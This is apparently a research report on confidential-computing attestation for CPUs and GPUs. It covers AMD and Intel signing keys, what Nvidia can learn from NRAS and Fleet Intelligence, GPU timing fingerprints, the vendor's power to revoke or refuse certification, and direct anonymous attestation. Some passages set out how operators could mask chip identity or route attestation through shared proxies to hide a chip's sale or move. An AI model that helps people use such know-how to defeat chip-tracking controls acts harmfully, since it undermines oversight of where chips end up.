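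If the VCEK signs the report, a relying party can still identify the chip when the report masks its ID, because the VCEK certificate needed to check the signature also contains the hardware ID. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024), a draft standard by a Google engineer, allows verifiers to take the ID from the certificate instead of the report. Even if both IDs were removed, a relying party could use the public key to link all reports from the same chip and firmware version.

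With masking enabled, a relying party that receives only the report does not know which certificate to request from AMD, so the operator has to supply it.

### How a cloud provider's shared key works

A cloud provider that wants to hide a chip's identity from its customers needs a signing key that is not specific to that chip. AMD offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) to providers that enrol with it. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and product. AMD keeps the seed in its Key Distribution Service and derives a different key from it for each firmware version. All of a provider's Milan CPUs with the same firmware therefore sign with the same VLEK.

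The provider has to install the key on each CPU separately:

1. The provider sends AMD the chip ID and the firmware version.
2. AMD computes the key material from the provider's seed and that version.
3. AMD encrypts the result with a transport key derived from the chip's own secret, so that only this chip can decrypt it.
4. The provider loads the encrypted material into the chip's firmware, which can then sign reports with the VLEK.

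AMD must hold each chip's secret, or a value derived from it, to carry out the third step. It also learns which chips a provider is setting up with the shared key. AMD specifies that the firmware deletes the key material when the reported firmware version changes, so the provider has to load new material for every CPU after such an update.

The VLEK certificate contains the cloud service provider's (CSP's) ID instead of the hardware ID. Glaze therefore distinguishes attestation "by chip" from attestation "by CSP". A request for a VLEK certificate specifies the provider and the firmware version, so AMD does not learn from it which chip a customer is checking.

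Installing the VLEK is not enough to hide the chip. The report still contains the chip ID unless the provider also sets MASK_CHIP_ID. The virtual machine can also choose which of the two keys signs the report, so a customer could request a VCEK signature and recognise the chip from that. The provider can prevent this by disabling the VCEK when it launches the virtual machine.

With all these settings, a customer who rents one virtual machine in March and another in April cannot tell from the signatures or chip IDs whether both ran on the same CPU. The customer can still link reports from a single virtual machine, because the firmware gives each virtual machine a report ID that lasts for its lifetime. The CPU model and firmware versions in the reports also narrow the set of CPUs that could have produced them.

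### Intel's and AMD's keys compared

In this table, offline verification means checking a report without contacting the vendor at that moment.

| | Intel DCAP | AMD VCEK | AMD VLEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key scope | One server at one security version | One CPU at one firmware version | A cloud provider's CPUs of one product at one firmware version |
| Identifier visible to the relying party | PPID in the certificate, and the quoting-enclave identifier in the quote | Hardware ID in the certificate, and the chip ID in the report unless masked | Provider's ID in the certificate, and the chip ID in the report unless masked |
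| When the vendor is contacted | At registration of servers with several CPUs, at certificate download, and for updates to shared lists and version data | At certificate download for each chip and firmware version, and for updates to the revocation list | When the provider gets key material for each chip and firmware version, at download of the shared certificate, and for updates to the revocation list |
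| Offline verification | Yes, with stored certificates, revocation lists and version data | Yes, with stored certificates and a revocation list | Yes, with stored certificates and a revocation list |

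## Who can recognise a chip from its attestations?

Nvidia can recognise its GPUs even after they change owners. It issued their certificates, and in the usual setup it receives each certificate, or at least its serial number, whenever somebody checks a chip. Operators and tenants can recognise only chips they have handled themselves, unless they pool their records. A GPU's attestation does not show what the chip was computing, but Nvidia has a monitoring service that collects much more than attestation requires. In small tests in 2026, researchers told individual GPUs apart by their timing, without using a key.

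### What each observer can link

In the privacy notice for NRAS, its online verifier, included in the *Introduction*, Nvidia says it collects IP addresses, the device's unique identity and certificates that "uniquely identify your GPU". It says it uses this data to provide the service and to help with security, debugging and troubleshooting. Nvidia promises to delete the data "when it is no longer needed for these purposes" but sets no fixed period. Security could justify keeping it for a long time, since an investigator may want to know where a compromised chip was two years ago.

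These records cover all of Nvidia's customers, so Nvidia can link a chip's attestations from before and after a sale. If it also records which chips it shipped to which buyer, it can link those attestations to a company's name. Intel and AMD could do the same with the chip identifiers they receive, though they receive these identifiers less often if operators store their certificates.

An operator can recognise its own chips without attestation, because it can read the serial numbers off the hardware. Attestation lets it recognise chips it no longer owns. If an operator sells some GPUs, keeps copies of their certificates and later rents GPUs from the buyer, it can check whether any of them are the ones it sold.

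A tenant, the company that rents the GPU, can use the certificates or the ueid in Nvidia's token to tell which of its own jobs ran on the same GPU, but it learns nothing about other tenants' jobs. However, a GPU has the same ueid for everyone, so two tenants can compare lists to find the chips they have both used.

Tenants can also estimate the size of a provider's fleet, using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a tenant rents 200 GPUs in March and another 200 in April, and 8 of the April GPUs were also in the March batch. The estimate is 200 × 200 / 8 = 5,000 GPUs. It is reliable only if the provider assigns GPUs roughly at random.

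A third-party verifier can link chips across all the customers that use its service. When Intel checks a CPU and its GPUs together, it can tell which GPUs are in which server. It also receives measurements of the virtual machine, which would let it recognise the same software image when it runs again. When Intel forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS, Nvidia presumably sees the address of Intel's service instead of the customer's. Nvidia can still recognise the chips from their certificates and the customer from any NRAS account key.

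An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, cannot read the certificates if the connection is encrypted. It can still see that a data centre contacts NRAS every morning, and it might estimate the number of GPUs from the amount of traffic. OCSP, the protocol for checking a certificate's status, does not require encryption, so anyone who intercepted an unencrypted query could read the certificate's serial number and recognise the chip the next time.

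A government can use legal process, such as a court order, to obtain and link whatever records the companies under its jurisdiction have kept. A local operator's records would cover that operator's chips, while Nvidia's could cover chips in many countries. A government that obtained both could connect a certificate to a tenant's name. Nvidia's retention rule matters because the company cannot hand over data it has deleted.

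### A constructed example: 256 GPUs appear abroad

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 256 servers with eight GPUs each and checks every GPU once a day through NRAS. For six months, Nvidia receives 2,048 device certificates a day, all from the operator's address range. Then 256 of the certificates stop arriving. Two weeks later, Nvidia receives those 256 from a network in another country, while the other 1,792 continue as before.

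Even before the move, Nvidia knows that the operator has at least 2,048 GPUs. The operator may also have GPUs that never attest. Nvidia can also infer some maintenance. If the eight certificates from one server disappear for three days and come back with a newer VBIOS version, staff probably took the server offline to update it. If seven come back along with one that Nvidia has not seen there before, staff probably replaced a GPU.

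The 256 GPUs that moved would fill 32 eight-GPU servers. If the operator submits each server's GPUs in one request, Nvidia can compare the groups before and after the move. Unchanged groups suggest that the servers moved whole, and new groups suggest that somebody took them apart.

Telling a resale from a relocation is harder. Nvidia can look up which company uses the new addresses and check whether the requests come with the same NRAS account key. A different company and a different account point to a sale, but the operator may have leased the servers out. The GPUs may not have moved, because a company can route its traffic through another country. The two-week gap makes a shipment more likely, since rerouting takes minutes.

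Nvidia cannot infer the workload from the GPU's report, which covers the firmware, configuration and software versions but not the model or the data. A daily check does not show whether the GPU was busy. If tenants attested at the start of every job, Nvidia could count the jobs but would not know what they were.

Nvidia also does not learn the chip's exact location. An IP address usually points to a country and often to a city, but not to a building. Timing can narrow this down. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used 169 public internet probes to time connections to a rented B200 GPU. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light *c*, so a round trip of *t* seconds means the machine is at most ½ × *t* × ⅔*c* from the probe. The shortest round trip was 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the GPU within 79 km of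 that probe. After discarding one probe with a physically impossible result, the researchers placed the GPU within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named.

What Nvidia can tell about the move depends on how the operator checks its GPUs.

| How the operator checks its GPUs | What Nvidia receives | What Nvidia can tell about the 256 |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS, contacted directly | Certificates, evidence and the site's address | They now connect from another country |
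| NRAS, through a proxy at the old site | Certificates, evidence and the proxy's address | They were absent for two weeks |
| Local verifier without a cache | Certificate serial numbers, firmware versions and the site's address | They now connect from another country |
| Local verifier with a cache at the old site | The same details, less often and from the cache's address | They may have been absent for a while |
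| Offline verifier | Requests for new data when somebody refreshes the store | Little or nothing |

A proxy or cache hides a chip's move only if the new site uses it too. An operator can arrange that between two of its own data centres, but an ordinary buyer of used GPUs would connect from its own network. A seller and buyer who wanted to hide a sale could share a proxy, so a familiar address does not prove that a chip has not moved.

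Even with an offline verifier, Nvidia can count the GPUs in a fleet if someone refreshes the stored status of each GPU's certificate separately. It does not learn when or where the GPUs attest.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, and is free to GPU owners, operators and cloud tenants. Nvidia first announced it as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

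The customer installs an open-source program, the agent, on each machine. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the customer enrols the agent by supplying an account key, which the agent exchanges for a token that it uses to send data to NVIDIA. Unenrolling deletes these credentials and stops the transfer. The agent can also run offline and write its data to local files, and NVIDIA's *Architecture* lists sending data to a remote service as optional.

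The agent monitors each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and errors, according to NVIDIA (2026). It also monitors the machine's CPU, memory, disk and network use, as well as its drivers and containers (packaged applications). It only reads this information and cannot change the GPU's settings.

Fleet Intelligence also checks the integrity of GPUs, daily or on demand. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail result to Fleet Intelligence. The check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although the service also supports Hopper. It applies to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode, so an operator that has never offered confidential computing may still send Nvidia evidence from every Blackwell GPU once a day.

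The dashboard groups machines by "compute zone", meaning a physical or cloud location. The operator can enter this label at enrolment, so it does not prove where a machine is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia now also uses telemetry and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, and that the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to identify a metropolitan area, but not a building.

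Nvidia could infer more from this data than it says it collects. With months of utilisation and power readings, it could see when a customer was busy. It might also be able to distinguish a training run, which can keep many GPUs busy for weeks, from a chatbot service whose load rises and falls over the day. Nvidia has not described either as a purpose of the service.

The agent can also read a machine's network interfaces and two of its identifiers, the system UUID and machine ID. Nvidia documents these as the output of a command that the customer runs locally, which does not show that the agent sends them. Customers can check whether it does by reading the source code or writing sample output to a file, but they cannot inspect what Nvidia does with the data on its servers.

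Nvidia also plans to gather "anonymous signals" about faults across all installations to train models that predict failures. Its announcement does not explain how Nvidia makes the signals anonymous. Each agent sends its data with credentials from a customer's account, so Nvidia would have to remove the link to the customer after the data arrives.

When Nvidia first announced the service, it said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Even if that is true, the company can follow a chip using its certificate, its network address and software on the host machine. Tom's Hardware concluded that Nvidia could not use the service to switch off smuggled GPUs, but could probably use the data to work out how they reached their location.

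### Who is harmed

Most data-centre GPUs belong to companies, so the main harm is to commercial secrecy. Nvidia already knows roughly how many GPUs it has sold to an operator. Utilisation is more sensitive, because an operator negotiating its next order may not want its supplier to know that a third of its GPUs are idle. Nvidia also runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud, so some customers may see it as a competitor.

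Tenants have less control than operators, because the operator usually decides whether to install the agent. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia could match a customer listed as needing 256 GPUs from June with 256 GPUs that become busy in June. It would then know roughly when an AI company was using its rented machines, without the company telling it.

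For foreign states, the concern is that Nvidia is subject to US law. A ministry that checks its own GPUs through NRAS tells Nvidia how many it has and roughly where they are. An intelligence agency would have good reason to verify its GPUs offline and to stay out of Fleet Intelligence if it has the choice.

Individual owners have the most familiar kind of privacy interest. Nvidia advertises NRAS for everything from single-GPU workstations to large data centres. If a workstation is in somebody's home, its certificate and IP address together come close to identifying a person. But Alpay and Alpay point out that many GPUs cannot be checked through the vendor, especially the consumer and workstation cards that people rent out through online marketplaces.

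Websites can also recognise a visitor's GPU by timing small drawing tasks on it. Laor, Mehanna and colleagues wrote a web page script that does this in *DRAWNAPART* (2022). Tiny differences in speed between the GPU's processing units let them tell apart devices with identical hardware and software. They tested the technique on 2,550 devices. Adding it to an existing tracking method raised the median time a device could be followed from 17.5 to 28 days, according to Bitdefender.

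### Recognising a GPU without its key

Data-centre GPUs have individual traits too, because manufacturing never produces two identical chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets random delays in the race. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so a verifier can pick a new seed each time, like a nonce.

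The researchers ran this test on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they stored eight runs as a reference and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of the two runs, they identified the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

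It is unclear how well this would work on a large fleet. If each wrong GPU had the same independent chance of matching better than the right one, an accuracy of 98.8% among 24 GPUs would fall to about 7% among 5,000. This rough estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the errors seem to come from occasional noisy runs, which repetition can correct. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more runs per GPU. They also say that researchers still have to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

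Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each of a GPU's 142 processing units takes to fetch data from a shared cache. They compared two L40 GPUs whose average times were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles. The pattern of times across the units differed much more, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the two GPUs, and a classifier told them apart every time. The pattern was unchanged after an hour at full load. But the study tested only two GPUs, and they ran different driver versions, so a larger test would have to rule out the driver as a cause.

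Alpay and Alpay also report 100% accuracy with a similar method, but the two GPUs they compared were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. As they acknowledge, this does not show that the method can separate two GPUs of the same model. Their stability result is more useful. Over six hours at full load, the RTX 5090's timings typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles.

These results limit what a scheme such as direct anonymous attestation could achieve for GPUs. The scheme would stop observers from linking reports through the key, but a tenant can run its own code on the GPU and measure the timing. All three teams worked on rented GPUs, and Alpay and Başaran needed no special privileges. A tenant could compare fingerprints from March and April to see whether it had the same chip both times, without knowing the serial number. To learn the serial number, it would need a reference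 fingerprint recorded when the chip's identity was known. Tee and Happel propose recording one for every chip before sale, so that a verifier could recognise a chip even if an attacker had extracted its key.

Hiding the key would still help against observers that only check signatures, such as a key broker or an online verifier, because the attestation report contains no timing measurements. Nvidia could in principle add a timing test to its driver or to the Fleet Intelligence agent, though the telemetry it lists includes no such test. A cloud provider that wanted its chips to be anonymous to tenants would have to disguise their timing as well as their keys. Random delays would slow every job, and a tenant could average them out by measuring repeatedly.

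## What power does a vendor gain from running verification?

A vendor that controls verification can make a chip fail attestation. It can refuse to certify the chip's key, revoke a certificate, change the reference values, cut off access to its services, set restrictive licence terms or close a service. The chip can still compute, but it becomes useless to any customer who sends decryption keys only to chips that pass. There appears to be no documented case of Nvidia, Intel or AMD deliberately doing any of this to a particular customer. Customers who use independent verifiers depend less on the vendor's services but still need its certificates and reference values.

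### A chip that fails attestation still computes

Nvidia once accidentally caused working GPUs to fail attestation. It repairs some Hopper GPUs with faulty memory by permanently switching off the bad memory channels, and the GPUs then work normally. But the repair changes a GPU's measurements, and Nvidia warned that drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate. If a repaired GPU had an older driver, a verifier would report a mismatch until the owner upgraded the driver.

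An owner who runs its own models on its own GPUs might never notice such a failure, because nobody needs to check. If an AI company were renting the GPU, however, its key broker would withhold the decryption key, and the operator would have a working GPU without the weights. The operator could still rent the GPU to customers who do not ask for attestation, whereas a kill switch would stop it for everyone.

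Some relying parties apply strict rules. Kostal (2026), in *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, drafts a standard format for attestation results from Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In its basic "all-or-nothing" scenario, the CPU, the virtual machine and every GPU must pass before the relying party releases a secret. One failing GPU in a group of eight would therefore block the other seven until the operator removed it from the virtual machine. The key server made by Anjuna, a confidential-computing software company, also rejects AMD CPUs if its copy of the revocation list is missing or too old, so a CPU can fail even though AMD has not revoked anything.

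A job that already has its key can continue until the next check. Suppose an operator has 300 servers and restarts ten each day in rotation. If all 300 began to fail attestation, half would be without their weights after 15 days and all after 30. If the customer checked every server hourly and stopped the jobs on any that failed, all the jobs would stop within an hour.

Phala Network's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes a small outage of this kind. Phala runs confidential virtual machines, and the Intel software that produces quotes stopped working on one of its servers. For 201 minutes, no virtual machine on that server could obtain attestation and no new ones could launch. Phala learned of the problem from a customer more than an hour after it began, and fixed it by restarting the software. The cause was on Phala's side, not in Intel's online services.

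### Refusing and revoking certificates

An Nvidia GPU carries its own device certificate, so Nvidia would have to revoke it to cut off a later owner. Intel and AMD issue certificates on request, so they could refuse to issue one. A CPU with a stored certificate would still pass verification for up to seven years, but a firmware update can change the key and require a new certificate. An operator that Intel had cut off might then have to choose between installing a security fix and keeping a certificate that matches. AMD's firmware can avoid this for a while by signing with the older version's key.

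A cloud provider that uses AMD's shared key depends on AMD more often, because it needs new key material for every CPU after an update. If AMD refused to supply it, the provider could go back to using each chip's own key. Its CPUs would still pass attestation, but its customers could recognise individual chips.

Enrolment lets a vendor choose whom it serves. AMD's shared key is only for providers that enrol. Intel's documentation is inconsistent about whether a subscription is required. One page labels the request for a server's certificate "Subscription Required", while other Intel documents describe the subscription key as optional.

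The clearest documented revocation followed an attack on Intel's CPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement dated 28 October, describes how researchers attached a device to a server's memory to learn about its encrypted contents. The researchers also built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel then updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to download versions issued after 9 November. The new lists should make the bot's attestations fail, but the sample verification tool that came with the bot used a stored list and would continue to accept them.

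Intel was responding to a proven compromise, not punishing a customer, but revocation applies to a chip regardless of who owns it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod points out that somebody could extract a key months or years before selling the CPU. Elod asks how a buyer could restore trust in such a CPU, and the thread shows no reply.

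AMD may not be able to revoke a single chip. It could refuse to issue new certificates for that chip, but verifiers would still accept any certificates the operator had stored.

### Changing reference values

A change to reference values can affect every chip of a given model. When Intel fixes a vulnerability, it publishes new signed data, and servers without the fix then get the result "out of date". Intel phases in the new data over a year because, it says, an immediate change could deny service to a large percentage of a relying party's users. For the updates it disclosed on 10 February 2026, verifiers could request the new data immediately but will receive it by default only from 10 February 2027, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*.

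The delay also helps operators that are slow to install fixes. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025), written for Fortanix, a company that offers attestation services, reports that Intel's old and new data used to overlap for at most six weeks. Intel extended this to six months for an update in March 2024 and to 12 months for one in November 2024. A verifier that relied only on Intel's signature could not tell which version it had received, so an operator could postpone a fix for a year without the customer noticing. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed version numbers that distinguish the two, but each verifier has to add the check itself.

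Intel sets the default, but relying parties decide what to accept. Phala Network (2026) scheduled six hours of maintenance for one server because out-of-date firmware would cause strict verifiers to reject its quotes, leading to temporary restrictions. Intel's customers also have some influence over when it enforces updates. Sahira_Intel announced in *Change to Planned Attestation Service (EPID) Enforcement Date for recent microcode/software updates* that Intel was postponing enforcement of its 2022 updates, partly because of feedback from partners.

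Even if a server has every fix installed, Intel's service returns "ConfigurationNeeded" instead of a clean result for several vulnerabilities when hyper-threading is on. Hyper-threading lets each processor core work on two tasks at once, so the owner may have to give up some performance by turning it off to satisfy a strict relying party. Some fixes also require a full restart of the server, which ends every virtual machine on it.

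Nvidia can make a driver or VBIOS version fail verification by revoking the certificate behind its manifest. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also mentions a "CERTHOLD" status. In the general standard for certificates, a hold is a suspension that the issuer can later lift. The usual remedy is to install another version, but Nvidia does not support downgrading its Hopper server firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. If Nvidia withdrew approval of the newer firmware, an owner might have to wait for the next release.

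### Controlling access and licences

At first, customers could use Nvidia's three attestation services without an account. In 2025, Nvidia announced that from 15 August it would require API keys, which customers create through an Nvidia account. The same notice described slowing down requests without a key, and Intel still treated the key as optional in June 2026, so Nvidia seems to limit anonymous requests rather than block them. The change also broke older software, because Nvidia says API keys for its revocation service work only with nvtrust 2.6.2 or later.

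Accounts make it easier for Nvidia to restrict one customer without affecting others. A customer that lost access to NRAS would get no more tokens from it. With a local verifier and stored data, the customer could keep verifying until the certificate statuses expired, perhaps after a day.

Nvidia also has contractual power over customers that run their own checks. It requires a paid licence for commercial use of its confidential computing, and the terms cover its verification software and Trust Outpost as well as its online services (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers must keep records of their commercial use during the subscription and for three years afterwards. Nvidia may audit those records, normally no more than once a year.

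The licence also covers companies that store Nvidia's results and pass them on. They must publish how often they refresh their copies, tell their users promptly about revocations, and allow users to go directly to Nvidia. Nvidia offers a separate free service for research, testing and development. It provides this service "as is", excludes production use, and forbids customers to use the output to develop competing products, such as a rival verifier, without written approval (NVIDIA, 2025).

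Licence terms do not change the evidence that a GPU produces. A customer that breached them could still verify its GPUs with stored data, but Nvidia could pursue the customer for unpaid fees.

### How Intel closed its EPID service

On 2 April 2025, Intel closed the attestation service for EPID, its older scheme that hid which CPU had signed. Intel said that many CPUs using the service were past the end of their support period, and that newer products worked only with DCAP. Its third-generation Xeon Scalable server CPUs, for example, never supported EPID, according to Intel.

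Intel announced the date in advance and limited access to the service's development environment from 29 September 2024, about six months before the closure. Some users knew more than ten months ahead. Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers use SGX, planned an upgrade for 21 May 2024 because Intel was going to end EPID the following year.

Everyone still using the service had to migrate. Intel offered two replacements: Intel Trust Authority, which Intel runs, and DCAP, which lets customers run their own verifier. Secret Network chose DCAP, which allowed it to use newer Xeon CPUs. A company whose CPUs supported only EPID would have had to replace them to keep using Intel's attestation. The old CPUs could still run programs in enclaves, but Intel no longer checked their quotes.

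The closure affected all users of the service, so it is not an example of a vendor targeting one customer. Customers who chose DCAP became less dependent on Intel's servers, but they had to accept certificates that identify individual machines.

Intel has retired other parts of its system more slowly. It first announced in late 2022 that it would close two old versions of its certificate service, according to Scott_R_Intel's *End of Life Reminder (Oct 31, 2025)*. It later extended the deadline by six months to 30 April 2026, according to Scott_R_Intel's *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*. Customers had to switch to version 4. Intel also expects to stop updating the Windows version of its DCAP software by the end of 2026, but it will continue to support Linux.

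### Why customers may want the vendor to do it

The vendor can warn everyone about a compromised chip at once. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel updated its lists, and any verifier that downloaded them could reject the bot's quotes. Without such a list, each software supplier has to act separately. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* describes how suppliers would do this for a group of older Intel CPUs. They would check that nobody still depended on those CPUs, then send their customers an update with a stricter policy.

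Customers who use a vendor's service also avoid running their own verifier, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the vendor. Phala's outage began in its own systems, and the company blamed poor monitoring for the slow response. The service also gives customers one company to hold responsible. Nvidia's paid licence includes a service-level agreement, but its free service does not.

These are good reasons to use a vendor's service, especially for a small company without security staff. But a vendor can revoke keys quickly without receiving evidence from every chip. Intel revoked the TEE.fail key through a list that anyone could download, and did not learn which servers each verifier was checking.

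### What independent verifiers change

With an independent verifier, the vendor takes no part in individual checks. Intel's DCAP lets a customer build a verifier on its own premises from open-source software, and Project Veraison provides components for building a verification service that can compare evidence with reference values. But the customer still needs data from the vendor. NVIDIA uses Veraison's tools to produce the reference-value files for its network devices, so a verifier built with the same tools would still check evidence against NVIDIA's values.

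In *OPERA*, Chen, Zhang and Lai (2019) designed an attestation service that any SGX developer can run. The service receives no information about which program is being attested or when. *MAGE* (2020) explains that an issuing enclave gives signing keys to attestation enclaves on other machines, and each of these signs evidence for the programs on its own machine. The code is public, so users do not have to trust whoever wrote it.

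Intel still has a role, because the enclave that issues keys must avoid giving one to a program that only imitates an Intel CPU. According to *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020), third-party services built on Intel's newer system still need an Intel enclave that acts as a certificate authority on each machine.

Cloud providers can also verify evidence for their customers. This reduces the vendor's role, but the provider often also operates the machines, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) similarly criticizes users' dependence on the platform's own assurances and verification.

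Self-hosted verification also depends on the vendor to keep the vendor's data valid. The certificate behind Intel's security-version data was due to expire on 21 May 2025. Kimura, whose company Datachain rejects expired data, asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement would arrive in time, and Intel issued one. If Intel had missed the deadline, Datachain's verifier would have had to reject every server or relax its rules. For offline checks of AMD CPUs, Anjuna's *Provisioning attestation certificates for offline verification* tells operators to install new certificates after each firmware update.

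Vendors keep control of certification because only they know which secrets went into genuine chips at the factory. A customer could, however, create its own reference values by measuring the firmware on a GPU it trusts, then accept only GPUs with the same measurements. But the customer would not know whether that firmware had a vulnerability, and would need to repeat the process after every update. The vendor writes the firmware and usually knows first when a version is unsafe.

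A server owner can take over some of the vendor's role by running its own certificate authority. Shang and colleagues built a prototype on an AMD server with a separate security chip. The owner's authority authenticates each machine when it registers, and later checks do not have to follow AMD's certificate chain, so AMD could revoke a certificate without automatically disqualifying the machine. This suits a company that uses its own servers. An outside AI company would have to trust the owner to register only genuine machines, and the owner may be the operator that the AI company wants protection from.

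The table shows how far each arrangement limits the vendor, assuming that the verifier follows the vendor's data wherever it uses them.

| Vendor's lever | Own verifier with live vendor data | Own verifier with stored vendor data | Owner's certificate authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to certify a key | Remains | Remains for new machines and some updates | Matters mainly at registration |
| Revoking a certificate | Remains | Delayed until the next refresh | Owner decides |
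| Changing reference values | Remains | Delayed until the next refresh | Remains unless the owner sets its own values |
| Refusing service access | Blocks new data | Takes effect when the data expire | Largely removed |
| Setting licence terms | Remains for Nvidia's software | Remains for Nvidia's software | Depends on the software used |
| Closing a service | Blocks new data | Takes effect when the data expire | Largely removed |

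Relying parties can also depart from the vendor's judgement, and it is easy for them to be stricter. In late 2025, Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades* set out the network's own plan to ban several older Xeon models. Being more lenient is riskier, because a relying party that ignores a revocation may send its secrets to an attacker who has the chip's key. If a vendor revoked a sound chip for commercial or political reasons, an AI company would struggle to tell this from a real compromise, and the cautious response would be to withhold the weights.

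## How can a chip prove it is genuine without saying which chip it is?

A chip can sign anonymously with its own secret key by proving that the key is certified, without revealing the key or the certificate. Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) works this way. It can also give a chip a pseudonym that stays the same for one verifier but that other verifiers cannot link to the chip. Anonymity makes it harder to revoke a chip. If a thief keeps a stolen key secret, every chip has to prove that it made none of the signatures on a list of suspicious ones, and the work grows with each signature added.

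### An intermediary that knows every chip

Engineers first faced this problem with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on a computer's motherboard. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, certified by its manufacturer. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes how the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, first tried to hide that key from verifiers. The group placed a trusted third party, called a privacy certification authority (privacy CA), between the TPM and the verifier.

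To attest, the TPM generates a new key pair and sends the public key to the privacy CA, using its endorsement key to identify itself. The privacy CA checks the endorsement key against its list of all valid ones and, if it is there, issues a certificate for the new key. The verifier sees only the new key and its certificate. If the TPM uses a different key for each verifier, the verifiers can't tell that they dealt with the same chip by comparing keys or certificates.

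Revocation is simple in this system. If someone extracts and publishes an endorsement key, the privacy CA removes that key from its list. The CA can also refuse a key that appears in suspiciously many requests, because many machines may be using copies of it.

The flaw is that the privacy CA can link every key to its chip. Suppose 5,000 chips each get a certificate for a new key every day for 30 days. Verifiers see 150,000 keys that appear unrelated, but the privacy CA can sort them into 5,000 histories, one for each chip. A verifier could do the same if it colluded with the privacy CA or obtained its records. The privacy CA also has to be online whenever a chip needs a new key certified, yet be as secure as an authority that normally works offline.

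Nvidia could become a privacy CA of this kind by leaving the ueid out of the tokens NRAS issues. Tenants could then no longer link their jobs through the tokens, but Nvidia could still link them.

### Proving knowledge of a secret number

DAA removes the intermediary with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The simplest example in Camenisch's account is Claus Schnorr's protocol. It works in a group, a set of numbers in which raising to a power is easy but reversing the operation is hard.

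Small numbers show the steps. In arithmetic modulo 23, only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 2⁷ = 128 becomes 13. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Suppose a chip has the secret *f* = 3 and has published *K* = 2³ = 8. It can prove that it knows *f* as follows:

1. The chip picks a random number *r*, say 5, and sends *t* = 2⁵ = 32, which becomes 9.
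2. The verifier sends a random challenge *c*, say 4.
3. The chip replies with *s* = *r* + *c* × *f* = 5 + 12 = 17, which becomes 6 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ equals *t* × *K*ᶜ. Here 2⁶ = 64 becomes 18, and 9 × 8⁴ also becomes 18.

An impostor who does not know *f* can prepare an answer to only one challenge for a given *t*, because anyone with correct answers to two different challenges could calculate *f* from them. The verifier learns nothing about *f*, because the random *r* masks it in the reply. The verifier could have produced an equally convincing record alone, by choosing *s* and *c* first and then calculating the *t* that fits.

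To turn this proof into a signature, the chip replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash of *t*, the other public values and the message. It must fix *t* before it can compute the hash, so it cannot choose *t* to suit the challenge. If anyone changes the message, the hash changes and the proof fails.

### How direct anonymous attestation works

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published DAA in 2004, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted it for version 1.2 of the TPM. To set up the scheme, the party that certifies chips, called the issuer, multiplies two large secret primes to get a 2,048-bit number *n*. It publishes *n* along with three other numbers, *R*, *S* and *Z*. Anyone can calculate powers modulo *n*, but only the issuer, who knows the primes, can feasibly calculate roots.

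The issuer also publishes a proof that it chose these numbers correctly, because malformed ones could undermine the chips' anonymity. Camenisch suggests that one representative could check this proof for all users.

Each chip then joins the group once. The steps below treat the secret *f* as one number, although the real scheme splits it into two 104-bit halves to make certificates faster to issue.

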